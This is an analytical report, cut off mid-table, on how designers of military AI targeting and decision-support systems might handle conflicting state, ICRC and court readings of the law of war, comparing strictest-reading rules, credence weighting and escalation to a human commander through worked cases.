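# Military AI under legal disagreement: applying the strictest reading, weighting readings by credence, or asking a human

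## Whose readings of the law of war conflict, and three ways a machine can respond

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, is the set of rules that bind the parties to an armed conflict. Most of its written rules on attacks in wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States never joined that treaty, but it accepts the central rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

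According to *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025), militaries worldwide already use AI for surveillance, targeting and decision support. Governments agree that the law of war applies to these systems, but they agree much less on what it requires. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) maps the positions of states and legal experts on autonomous weapons and finds several basic questions unsettled, including whether a user may direct such a weapon at a class of targets or only at one specific target.

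A commander facing such a dispute has been trained in one answer and can often ask a lawyer, but software has only what its designers put into it. If one interpretation permits a strike and another forbids it, the program will still produce some output, so its designers will have settled the conflict even if they never thought about it. No treaty will solve this problem for designers soon. In November 2026 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for talks on autonomous weapons, gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

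### The rules and their readers

Distinction requires a force to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

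A reading is one body's interpretation of what a rule in the law of war permits or forbids. The reading that matters most to a soldier is the one in his own state's manual. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls the American manual "authoritative legal guidance" for the department's personnel, while an earlier release, *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual*, uses the softer word "guide". The manual is not a statute, but in practice it is binding because any discussion of the law of war in a subordinate official publication must be consistent with it, as a speaker explained at the meeting recorded in Chatham House's *The US and the Laws of War*. The manual therefore settles which reading American forces apply, but it does not bind other forces.

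The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war and assists victims of war, but it cannot bind anyone. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, presents the ICRC's own "views" to assist states. Those views still carry weight because the people who work on these rules use the ICRC's studies as a common reference. For example, Bruun and colleagues' table of the main obligations on attacks lists the rule numbers from the ICRC's study of customary law next to the treaty articles.

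Under Article 59 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, that court's decisions bind only the parties, and only in the particular case. An international criminal tribunal decides only the charges against the accused before it. Outside the case, a judgment is only persuasive authority, and later courts and government lawyers cite its reasoning or explain why they reject it.

No body stands above these three with power to declare one reading correct for every state.

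### Doubt about the law and doubt about the facts

Suppose a camera clearly shows an enemy soldier waving a white flag. States disagree about what the flag means. Drawing on a study by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, the ICRC counts Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among the states that take it as a sign of intent to surrender, and Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that take it as a sign of intent to negotiate. Nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered. A wish to negotiate does not by itself give him that protection, though other rules protect an envoy who comes forward under the flag. This is a case of legal doubt, in which the facts are known but the meaning of the rule is unsettled.

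In cases of factual doubt, by contrast, the rule is agreed but the facts are uncertain. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that loiters over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests it recognises armoured vehicles 99 per cent of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. A bus full of schoolchildren is protected on every reading of the law, so the doubt is about whether the object below is a bus.

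The remedies differ too. Trumbull's commander can sharply reduce the danger to children by flying the drone at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools. More testing or a better sensor would also help. But even a perfect sensor would not resolve the question of the white flag.

Additional Protocol I presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, but the presumption appears to cover doubt about facts, not disagreement about the law. Article 50(1) applies to doubt "whether a person is a civilian". Article 52(3) applies to doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is being used to make an effective contribution to military action. If everyone knows how a building is used, and states disagree only on whether that kind of use makes it a military objective, there is no doubt about use for Article 52(3) to resolve. The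 presumption applies even less to the flag-waving soldier, since everyone agrees that he is a combatant and the dispute is about whether he has surrendered. Neither article is expressly limited to factual doubt, so this conclusion is inferred from their wording, and the line will blur where the meaning of "civilian" is itself disputed. A designer who codes "if in doubt, treat as civilian" has therefore addressed factual doubt but not these legal disagreements.

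### How much room each system leaves for a legal question

A decision-support system proposes or assesses targets for a human who decides. It leaves the most room for legal advice when staff use it early in the targeting process. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers) divides that process into six steps, from the analysis of goals to execution and assessment, and places most of the legal tests in the steps where staff choose targets and weapons. Legal questions that arise there can still go to an adviser. During execution, a shorter version of the same cycle runs, leaving less time for advice. The ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) credits these tools with quicker and wider analysis of information but warns that users may find it extremely difficult to verify an output's accuracy. Even an officer with ten minutes to consider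 a target may therefore be unable to see what the recommendation is based on. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, Zhou and Greipl (2024) accordingly look for limits on design and use that would ensure humans still make the legal determination.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. (The UN expert group's 2026 definition, as quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers only engagements that result in loss of life.) In another of Trumbull's examples for the Lieber Institute, the weapon loiters over 100 square miles for 24 hours in search of tanks, and its user does not know which tank it will hit, or where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period. Any conflict between readings must therefore also be resolved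 before launch. The ICRC also notes that an operator supervises almost all present autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene after launch, but this requires a working link and events slow enough for a person to follow.

Unlike a target-recognition program, a language model that drafts legal assessments can set out two readings side by side. Producing a draft does not fire a weapon, so a lawyer can read it at the pace the operation allows. But a fluent draft may present one reading as settled law, leaving the lawyer unaware that the rule is disputed. There is little evidence on this use. The nearest test, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), measured how far the targeting behaviour of language models departed from the law of war, which is a different task from drafting an opinion on a disputed rule.

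### The state reading alone, and three alternatives

The baseline is to apply only the state's reading. Designers encode the manual's interpretation along with the rules of engagement. These orders set when, where and against whom a military may use force, and they may be stricter than the law. An American system would treat the white flag as a request to talk.

Under a strictest-reading rule, the system permits an act only if every reading on a list permits it, so a single prohibition blocks the act. If the list includes the French or the Belgian reading of the white flag, the system holds fire even if the American manual permits firing.

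Credence weighting replaces the list of vetoes with probabilities. Designers give each reading a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct, and the system weights each reading by its credence. The simplest version adds up the credences of all the readings that forbid the act and blocks it if the sum passes a threshold. If, for illustration, the designers put 0.6 on "negotiate" and 0.4 on "surrender", the 0.4 is enough to block the attack at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.5. Fuller versions also account for how bad each kind of mistake would be.

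Under escalation, the software detects that the readings diverge, holds the action, and sends the case to a named human, who decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for much of this process. Software checks each engagement against the mission's orders before the system acts, and it either refuses an engagement outside those orders or passes it to an identified commander with the details attached. Conflicts between readings would need a separate trigger, but the software could send them to a commander through the same channel.

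### The case for staying with the state reading

The case for the baseline is stronger than its simplicity suggests, and it begins with responsibility. As Blycha and colleagues put it, "each state answers for the conduct of its own forces", and the state that answers for them has the best claim to choose the interpretation. In the American case, military and civilian lawyers from across the department spent several years making that choice. An engineer who adds a foreign manual or an ICRC paper to the target check overrules those lawyers without authority.

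Commanders also learn the law from their own manual and plan by it, so they can predict what the machine will block if it follows the same reading. If it follows another, it may block an attack that their manual treats as lawful, and they will find this out in the middle of an operation.

Armies already work together under conflicting readings of the law without merging them. Many partners of the United States have accepted treaty duties that it has not, or hold what the Lieber Institute's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* calls "more restrictive interpretations of customary law". Coalitions usually divide tasks so that each force does what its own law allows. Planners record the differences as national caveats, which are limits that a state sets on what its forces may do in a coalition. *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability* describes a matrix of such limits and says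 it is unrealistic to hope that allies will adopt a single interpretation. On this view, a machine belongs to one force and should follow that force's law, as its soldiers do.

The argument from responsibility has a weakness, though. A state answers for its forces under international law to other states and sometimes to courts, which will judge by their own reading of the law. If the state's manual is wrong, having followed it is no defence. That worry is plausible, since a critic of an earlier edition of the American manual, writing for Just Security, objected to a handful of propositions that "few, if any, other states endorse". The baseline is riskier where fewer other states share the state's reading.

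### Where the options come from

No source found so far presents this choice for military AI as one between the state reading and the three alternatives. This report has to assemble that comparison from coalition practice, machine ethics and the theory of moral uncertainty.

States that fight in coalitions disagree about the law of war and routinely record their disagreements. In *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, Goddard distinguishes states that have different obligations from states that hold "varying interpretations of the same obligations". The varying interpretations are harder for a machine to handle, because they can't be identified from a list of ratified treaties. Coalitions manage both kinds of difference by moving tasks between forces, but this isn't possible for a single weapon on its way to a target.

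The idea of a hard constraint comes from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral or legal limits into software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a control module for war robots. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as taking in treaties and rules of engagement and regulating what the robot may do. A strictest-reading rule is a governor of this kind that uses several sources of law instead of one.

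The closest design for the law of war itself comes from Kwik and colleagues, who write proportionality as a ratio. An attack is legal if IH/MA ≤ p, where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage, and p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. They treat the legal requirements as "universal and non-derogable" and let each state add its own policies on top, so the design represents national differences only as policy. But whoever sets p and MA is also choosing a reading of the law, because two states can accept the formula and still disagree about p or about what belongs in MA. Some states count the advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts.

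Credence weighting borrows from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which is about how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Applying that work to legal readings is an analogy, and it needs numbers that no court or manual provides. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on civilian AI, offers a related measure, of how much interpreters disagree. It has a range of reasonable interpreters apply the same rules to one scenario and measures the spread of their verdicts with Shannon entropy. The entropy is 0 when everyone agrees. With two possible verdicts, it is 1 bit at an even split and about 0.47 bits at nine to one. A high value would flag a case for escalation to a human. It would not give the credences, because the share of interpreters who hold a reading is not the probability that the reading is right.

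## Recording where the readings diverge

Applying the strictest reading, weighting readings by credence, and escalating to a human all require someone to have first drawn up a register of disagreements. This register lists the rules on which the readings differ, with each reading and its source.

Michael Schmitt's 2024 survey for the Lieber Institute is the place to start for an American system. It covers fourteen topics on which the United States differs from its likely partners, from combatant status to tear gas. Schmitt attributes many of the differences to the weight the United States gives military necessity, and notes that it is usually in the minority but seldom alone. He also warns that the survey is incomplete and unofficial, and that a state can change its position abruptly. The survey is useful for finding the entries, but a compiler should fill them in from the manuals, treaties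 and judgments themselves.

### Building an entry

For example, most states accept the rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a single entry for the whole rule would show almost no disagreement. The compiler has to split it into questions that states can answer differently: who counts as a civilian, how close the link between act and harm must be, how long the loss of protection lasts, and what to assume in case of doubt.

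The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) already divides the question into three conditions, all of which must hold. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain kind, must cause that harm directly, and must aim to support one side against the other. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), in its December 2016 edition, addresses much of the same subject through a list of considerations that "may be relevant", such as how near the act is to the fighting. Required conditions and a list of factors can produce different answers even when the items match, so this difference should have its own line in the record.

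Under each question the compiler copies each body's answer in its own words, with the paragraph number, the date of the edition and the date of the last check. The standing of the source belongs there too. A commentary in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* points out that the American manual gives the Defense Department's position, which other parts of the government may not share. (Articles of War is the Lieber Institute's online journal.)

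The entry must also name the kind of armed conflict. The United States opposes the limits that Additional Protocol I places on attacks against dams in wars between states, but Schmitt finds no significant American opposition to similar limits in Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on certain conflicts within a state. An entry that reads only "dams: United States objects" would be wrong for those internal conflicts.

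The next thing to record is the cause of the gap. Under Goddard's distinction, the two states either have different obligations or interpret the same obligation differently. A quick test is whether the gap would close if the state outside the treaty ratified it. The United States and Germany disagree about tear gas even though both are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so ratification cannot close that gap. A designer can sensibly ask how likely each reading is to be correct only when the states interpret a shared rule differently, because then they cannot both be right about it. When their obligations differ, both may be right about what binds them.

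The two kinds overlap where someone argues that a treaty rule has become customary law, and an entry for such a rule needs both labels. For example, the ICRC considers the ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment to be customary law, and the United States disagrees.

Last, the compiler lists the acts for which the readings give different answers, since many legal disagreements change nothing in practice. The Department of Defense treats membership of a hostile armed group as a ground for attack in itself, while some states regard the members as civilians who continuously take part in hostilities. The department observes that the two approaches may lead to the same result, and they do for the group's riflemen. They may differ on the group's cook, because American lawyers can treat someone who performs a military support role as part of the group, while the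 ICRC regards preparing food for fighters as indirect support. The compiler therefore records the cook's case, because an engineer can test a system on it but not on a note that membership is disputed.

### Who loses protection, and for how long

Direct participation is the hardest entry to fill, because the readings part ways on three of its questions: causation, duration and membership.

On causation, the ICRC requires that the act bring about the harm in one causal step, or form an integral part of a concrete military operation that does so. It treats building up a side's general capacity to fight as indirect participation. It argues that any looser standard would cover the entire war effort, including people who supply food, fuel or money, and would leave much of the population open to attack. The Department of Defense also includes acts that "effectively and substantially contribute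 to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations", an approach that *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) describes as more expansive than the ICRC's.

The two readings differ on fewer cases than their wording suggests. Both generally protect a worker in a state's munitions factory far from the fighting, and both allow an attack on a civilian driving ammunition to the front line. They differ on cases in between, such as Schmitt's example of a person who makes improvised bombs in the area of operations. He expects the United States to call this direct participation and the ICRC not to.

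On duration, the ICRC holds that a civilian loses protection during each specific act of participation, including preparation and the journey there and back, and then regains it. Critics call this a revolving door. The ICRC accepts the phrase but defends the result, arguing that past participation is a poor guide to what a civilian will do next and that soldiers in the field could not reliably identify who has a settled intention to fight again. The Department of Defense replies that this would protect a part-time guerrilla better than a uniformed soldier, whom the enemy may attack while he sleeps. It holds that a person with a pattern of participation remains a target between acts. Both agree that nobody may attack someone who took part once and has stopped for good, so the dispute is about people who take part repeatedly and are at home between acts.

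Much of this disagreement is about who counts as a member of an armed group. Like the United States, the ICRC rejects the revolving door for members of organised armed groups, and for nearly the same reason, that it would give them an advantage over state forces. But it counts as members only people with a "continuous combat function", whose lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command hostile acts. It treats recruiters, financiers and people who only make or smuggle weapons outside specific operations as civilians. Schmitt cites Denmark as a state that has adopted this test.

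The American test is wider. It considers formal signs such as a rank or an oath, and conduct such as using the group's safehouses, travelling its clandestine routes or doing work that resembles combat support in a regular army. A review for the Reiss Center on Law and Security warns that these indicators could expose people with only weak links to the group's military operations to attack. The readings also differ on how a person leaves the group. The Department of Defense requires a former member to show clearly that he has quit, whereas the ICRC accepts conduct such as a lasting return to civilian life and presumes he is protected as a civilian if doubt remains.

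### Objects that feed a war or a population

The United States accepts the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, and the disagreement is purely over how to interpret it. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. No state disputes that tanks and tank factories qualify. Schmitt reports that the United States also includes "war-sustaining" objects, without which the enemy could not keep up its war effort. The usual examples are oil sold by the Islamic State group and the Taliban's drug income. American lawyers argue that attacks on such objects may shorten a war and so spare civilians. The mainstream objection is that revenue is too remote from the fighting, because money has to be turned into weapons or wages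 before it contributes to military action, and destroying its source seldom offers a definite advantage.

The gap between the readings is easy to overstate. The Department of Defense supports its view that oil facilities are military objectives by citing NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, which destroyed or badly damaged all of Yugoslavia's oil refineries. But a refinery that supplies an army with fuel can qualify on the narrower reading too. The readings give different answers only where the enemy gets money from the oil and no fuel.

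Article 56 of Additional Protocol I protects dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with a few narrow exceptions. The United States rejects the article and relies on the ordinary rules of distinction and proportionality, with extra precautions where the danger is greater. This is chiefly a treaty gap, and it matters for attacks that might cause severe civilian losses that are not excessive relative to the military advantage. An attack that leaves the dam standing raises less of a problem. According to an account that the Department of Defense quotes, American aircraft put twelve laser-guided bombs through the roof of the Lang Chi power plant in North Vietnam in June 1972 and destroyed its generators without breaching the dam. Under Article 56, the planners would still have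 had to consider whether the raid risked a breach, regardless of the outcome.

Food and water supplies need a more careful entry because they involve both kinds of gap. Article 54 bans attacking crops, drinking water installations and similar objects in order to deny civilians or the enemy sustenance. It lifts that ban if the enemy uses the object in direct support of military action, but still forbids any action likely to starve the civilian population or force it to move. Rosa-Lena Lauterbach, in Articles of War's *NATO Interoperability When Targeting Indispensable Objects* (2024), finds no clear equivalent of that final limit in the American account of customary law. The American manual repeats the treaty's wording but expresses doubt that all of it is custom, and it applies a proportionality test to attacks meant to starve enemy forces. So if enemy troops use an irrigation canal as a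 defensive line and destroying it would leave a district without food, the treaty forbids the attack, but the American reading might permit it.

The entry itself should include the word "appears", because Lauterbach describes the American text as ambiguous. The treaty's parties do not agree either. One paragraph of the British manual says that the starvation rule does not apply to objects in direct support of military action, while another quotes Article 54 including its limit. A compiler should enter both paragraphs without choosing between them.

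### The presumption of civilian status

In its 2015 manual, the Department of Defense denied that customary law contains any presumption that a person or object is civilian. It kept that position in the December 2016 edition and reversed it in July 2023. A post in Articles of War describes the department's earlier view as long-standing and says it held that a presumption was neither legally required nor a good idea in operations. According to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the 2023 update also rewrote the section on assessing information before an attack and added one on precautions to verify targets.

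This change closes much of the gap with Additional Protocol I described in the earlier section on doubt about facts. The remaining question is how much information it takes to overcome the presumption. In its announcement, the Department of Defense stressed that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. Lawfare argued that judging the effect of the change requires looking at how decision-makers may overcome the presumption. The ICRC also applies the presumption to doubt about whether a known civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities, which Article 50(1) does not mention. A test case for this question is a farmer digging beside a road at night.

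### What courts have added

The courts' column will always have fewer entries than the others, but three judgments show what it can hold.

In 2011 a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly for unlawful shelling of towns in August 1995. The judges accepted that gunners had aimed at a military objective if a shell landed within 200 metres of it, and they treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In November 2012 the Appeals Chamber held unanimously that the trial judges had no adequate basis for the 200-metre figure, and by three votes to two it overturned the convictions. It set no other distance, so the entry should record that the case established no fixed margin of error.

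The International Criminal Court's 2021 appeal judgment on Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, concerns the meaning of "attack". Prosecutors argued that the word covered the looting of a hospital and acts against a church after an assault. A majority of the judges rejected that ground of appeal, but they wrote separately on how far the word extends beyond combat. This matters to a designer because proportionality and the main precautions apply to attacks. If blowing up an empty building in a captured town is not an attack, other rules govern it, and a target check built around attacks would apply the wrong ones. The judgment is only indirect evidence of what the word means in Additional Protocol I, because the judges were interpreting a crime in the court's own statute.

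The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 judgment on targeted killings bears most closely on direct participation. The government argued that terrorists were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the court rejected this and held that suspects remain civilians, whom the state may target only while they take a direct part in hostilities. This conflicts with the American view of membership. On causation, the court came closer to the American view, holding that people who plan an attack or send the attacker also take a direct part. On duration, it held that civilians who have broken away from hostilities regain protection, but habitual fighters do not regain it between attacks. For the wide range of cases in between, it found that customary law was unsettled and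 that each case had to be examined individually.

The court also attached conditions, including, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court allows conditional targeted killings*, an assessment of civilian harm beforehand and an independent investigation afterwards. The Supreme Court of Israel's own summary, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, places its analysis under the law of international armed conflict. The register should note this before anyone applies the ruling to a civil war.

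In its footnotes, the Department of Defense quotes the court's passages on planners and on the revolving door to support its own reading. A compiler who relied on those quotations without reading the judgment would record the court as agreeing with the American position and miss that the court disagrees with it on membership.

### Three cases

The three cases below hold the facts fixed, so that only legal doubt remains.

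In **Case A**, a state is in conflict with an armed group. A man has been regularly assembling roadside bombs for the group for months, in a workshop in a town well away from any fighting. Other people collect the bombs, store them and decide later where to use them. He holds no rank. The proposed attack is on the man himself.

The ICRC's guidance covers almost this exact situation. Assembling and storing a bomb in a workshop is indirect participation, unlike planting or detonating it, and a person who only manufactures weapons outside specific operations is not a member of the group, so he is protected. He would lose that protection if he built the bomb for a particular planned attack, even one far away and days later, because the ICRC treats preparation for a specific hostile act as part of that act.

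The US Department of Defense lists bomb assembly as direct participation in hostilities if it happens "in close geographic or temporal proximity" to the bomb's use. That example does not settle the case of a distant workshop with a store of bombs. The bomb-maker's membership in an armed group probably does, because regular work of this kind for the group resembles combat support in an army. The American reading therefore permits the attack on most views of the facts, but more because of his place in the group than because he makes bombs.

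The workshop is a separate target from the bomb-maker. The ICRC says an ammunition truck remains a military objective even when its civilian driver is protected, and that an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. By the same logic, a force could attack the workshop and count the bomb-maker in the proportionality assessment. A system that treats the man and the building as one target would hide the disagreement.

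**Case B** is an oil depot owned by an armed group, which sells all the oil to civilian traders and spends the proceeds on fighters and weapons. The depot can be a military objective on the American reading, as a war-sustaining object, though an attack must still satisfy the rules on proportionality and precautions. It is a civilian object on the mainstream reading. Most of the disagreement would disappear if the group's trucks also refuelled there.

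In **Case C**, enemy fighters are firing from behind a crowd of civilians whom they have forced into place. A unit can use tear gas to disperse the civilians, or shoot at the fighters and expect to hit some of the civilians. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents as a "method of warfare". As Schmitt explains, the United States reads that phrase narrowly and permits tear gas where an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack and the gas can reduce civilian casualties. The German manual of 2013 prohibits using irritants to fight the adversary in armed conflict. Rule 75 of the ICRC's customary law study repeats the treaty's phrase, so its wording alone doesn't settle whether the unit may use tear gas.

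Lethal fire at the fighters is lawful in principle on all these readings, subject to proportionality and precautions. In Case C, the rule on precautions requires the unit to choose the means that limits civilian harm, which favors the gas. But the unit can choose only among lawful means, and the gas is unlawful on the German reading, so on that reading the unit must either shoot or hold fire.

The table records the readings on each case. A blank cell would mean that a search found no statement, and "unsearched" means that the compiler has not yet looked.

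| Proposed act | American reading | Other states | ICRC | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack the bomb-maker | Probably permits, because of his work for the group | Denmark: continuous loss of protection requires a continuous combat function | Forbids, unless he is preparing a specific attack | Israel: permits only if he takes a direct part; unclear cases need individual examination |
| B: attack the oil depot | Permits, within proportionality and precautions | Mainstream reading: forbids | Unsearched for objects | Unsearched |
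| C: use tear gas on the screened fighters | Permits, to reduce civilian casualties | Germany: forbids | Forbids as a "method of warfare"; wording does not settle this use | Unsearched |

### How a register goes wrong

In Case B, it would be wrong to enter "forbids" for the ICRC on the basis of its guidance on direct participation. The guidance classes financing as a war-sustaining activity and treats it as indirect participation, but it concerns persons, and a depot is an object. It would be worse to leave the cell blank and let the software treat a blank as no objection, because an unfinished search would then count as permission. The same caution applies to states. Schmitt's finding that Washington has not significantly opposed the rule on dams in Additional Protocol II is weaker evidence than a statement accepting the rule. The register therefore needs separate codes for "permits", "silent"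 and "unsearched", and the software should never convert "silent" or "unsearched" into "permits".

Entries also go out of date, sometimes without any public sign. Anyone who copied the American position on the civilian presumption from the 2016 manual had the wrong answer after July 2023. That change was announced, but according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. An outside reviewer or an ally could cite the 2018 text in good faith and be two revisions behind, since there was another update in September 2024. Treaty membership also changes. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the convention on cluster munitions. Dates can also be wrong from the start. The American manual dates the Israeli judgment to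 December 2005, a year before the court delivered it.

Another error is to record policy as law. In 2014 the United States undertook not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration reversed that policy and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, but the United States remained outside the treaty banning the mines throughout. A register that recorded the 2014 commitment as the American reading of the law would have shown the law changing twice, when only policy had changed. Governments have their own reason to keep the two separate. Lauterbach quotes a concern that, if the United States follows a stricter rule as a matter of policy, others may take this as acceptance that the rule is customary law. According to Lawfare, even the 2023 manual leaves the line between law and policy unclear.

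Rules of engagement can mislead in the same way. American forces may use force in self-defence against a "hostile act" or "demonstrated hostile intent". The Department of Defense says that supplying weapons close to where they will be used commonly counts as direct participation in hostilities but does not necessarily meet that standard. If a unit's orders allow only self-defence, its soldiers may have to leave the supplier alone even though the law permits an attack. The compiler should record those orders in a separate field, or the register will show a legal prohibition that the United States does not recognise.

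The hardest mistake to spot is treating a dispute about how to apply a rule as a dispute about what it means. In the Gotovina case, the argument on appeal over the 200-metre standard was about the evidence for the accuracy of particular guns. A different gun or better evidence could have given a different number without any change in the law, even though the standard looks like a legal rule and would be easy to code. Case A contains both kinds of dispute. Two American lawyers may agree that closeness to the bomb's use matters but disagree on whether 30 kilometres is close. Their dispute is about application and belongs with training and guidance on the American test. The ICRC says that closeness in time or place can only be an indication and that the causal link is what counts. This disagreement belongs in the register because it is about what the rule means.

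One way to tell a dispute about what the law means from a dispute about how it applies is to give both sides the same complete set of facts and ask each to write down its test before giving its answer. If the tests match but the answers differ, the dispute is about application. If the tests differ, the compiler has a divergence to record, even if both sides give the same answer on those facts.

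## Writing the strictest reading into a system

Once the register exists, the strictest-reading rule takes one line to write. In any situation the system has some set of possible acts, including holding fire, and reading i permits a subset of them, P_i. With n readings on the list, the system may choose only from

S = P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n

which is the set of acts that every reading permits. Adding a reading to the list can shrink S or leave it as it was, but can never enlarge it.

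In Case A, the bomb-maker, suppose the force can attack the man at home, attack his workshop, or keep watching. The American reading probably permits all three. The ICRC's reading forbids attacking him at home and allows attacking the workshop only if the attacker counts his likely death as civilian harm. S therefore contains watching and, on the ICRC's terms, attacking the workshop. Those terms include precautions for the man's sake, so the force would have to strike while he is out, if feasible. The strict rule changes what the force aims at and when, but the force can still attack the group's bomb supply.

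In Case B, the oil depot, the attack drops out of S because the mainstream reading forbids it.

In both cases one reading permits everything the other permits and more. S is therefore the set that the stricter reading permits, and "the strictest reading" refers to a position that somebody actually holds.

Before the rule can run, someone has to decide how it handles the register's other codes. If a body is silent on a question, the system should leave it off the list for that question, because it has no reading to apply. If silence counted as refusal, the system would block every attack on an oil depot because one court had never heard a case about them. If a body is marked "unsearched", the system should block the act until someone finishes the search, because the body may well have forbidden it. If a body's answer is conditional, the condition should go into the description of the act.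 The Israeli court, for example, permits an attack on a man who is taking a direct part in hostilities, so the entry should describe an attack on such a man, and the system then needs evidence that he is taking a direct part.

### Cases with no strictest reading

In Case C, where fighters fire from behind civilians, the German reading forbids tear gas, so the unit may shoot or hold fire. The American reading allows tear gas, but if it would stop the fighters about as well as bullets, the rule on precautions forbids shooting, so the unit may use gas or hold fire. Each reading permits an option the other forbids, so neither is stricter, and holding fire is the only option both permit.

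An engineer might well build a different program, one that pools all the prohibitions first and then picks the least harmful of the effective acts that remain. The German prohibition rules out the gas, which leaves shooting as the only way to stop the fighters, so the machine shoots. Both programs apply "the strictest reading" in some ordinary sense, but the first does not respond when the unit is under fire, while the second may kill civilians whom American soldiers, following their own manual, would have tried to disperse.

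The United States makes the same kind of argument for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area. Many bomblets fail to explode and endanger civilians afterwards, which led to the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. Schmitt's survey for the Lieber Institute cites the Department of Defense's example of attacking a military objective such as a dam, where bomblets may be less likely than other munitions to release the water. The State Department argued more generally, on an archived page titled *Cluster Munitions*, that these weapons can often cause much less collateral damage than a single larger bomb or shell.

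In a 2015 explanation of vote quoted in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the American government limited that claim to munitions that leave little unexploded ordnance. Schmitt describes a dud-rate limit of 1 per cent as American practice since 2018. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), a policy of November 2017 essentially reversed the plan for that limit. The policy lets commanders use less reliable munitions in extreme situations and sets no deadline for replacing them. A designer who accepts the argument about dams should therefore accept it only for munitions whose reliability has been tested.

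A list that includes strict rules on targets as well as weapons avoids the problem at the dam. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I would block an attack that risked a deadly flood, whatever the munition. The riskier bomb passes the filter only if the designer has taken the weapon ban from one source and left out the limit on the target.

The strictest reading is harder to apply to incendiary weapons. The protocol that restricts them bars air-delivered incendiaries against a military objective within a concentration of civilians. The United States joined it in 2009 but reserved the right to use them there if it judged that they would cause less harm than other weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of an enemy biological weapons plant, where fire may lower the risk of releasing the germs. A strict rule that ignored the reservation could leave explosives as the only permitted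 means of attacking such a plant.

The bans may still be justified despite these examples. One argument for banning tear gas in battle is that soldiers may mistake it for a lethal gas and retaliate with one. Over a whole war, the ban could save more lives than are lost because of it in cases like Case C. But a program that compares the acts available at one moment can't count that benefit, so its designers must decide beforehand whether to respect the ban for its long-term effects.

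**Duties to act** cause a different failure. If a reading requires one particular act, its P_i contains only that act and excludes even doing nothing. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the law. *Closer to home*, in the International Review of the Red Cross, divides this into a negative duty not to encourage or assist violations and a positive duty to take active steps to bring the parties to respect the law. These duties can conflict. Suppose a coalition's software manages intelligence for a partner that has a poor record and is about to shell a town. One reading of the positive duty might require the coalition to send the partner its map of where civilians are sheltering. A strict reading of the negative duty might forbid sending that partner any data it could use for targeting, including the map. No act satisfies both readings, so S is empty.

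If S is empty, a program would normally do nothing, which in this example means withholding the map. Its designers would then have put the prohibition ahead of the duty, probably without noticing. The register should keep duties in a separate field, and the program should escalate when S is empty.

Designers can also go wrong by applying strictness to the parts of a test instead of its result. In the proportionality formula of Kwik and colleagues, IH/MA ≤ p, one reading might take a narrow view of both harm (IH) and advantage (MA). Another might take a wide view of both, counting later effects on civilians and the advantage from the whole operation. The numbers below are invented.

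| | Harm (IH) | Advantage (MA) | IH/MA | Limit (p) | Result |
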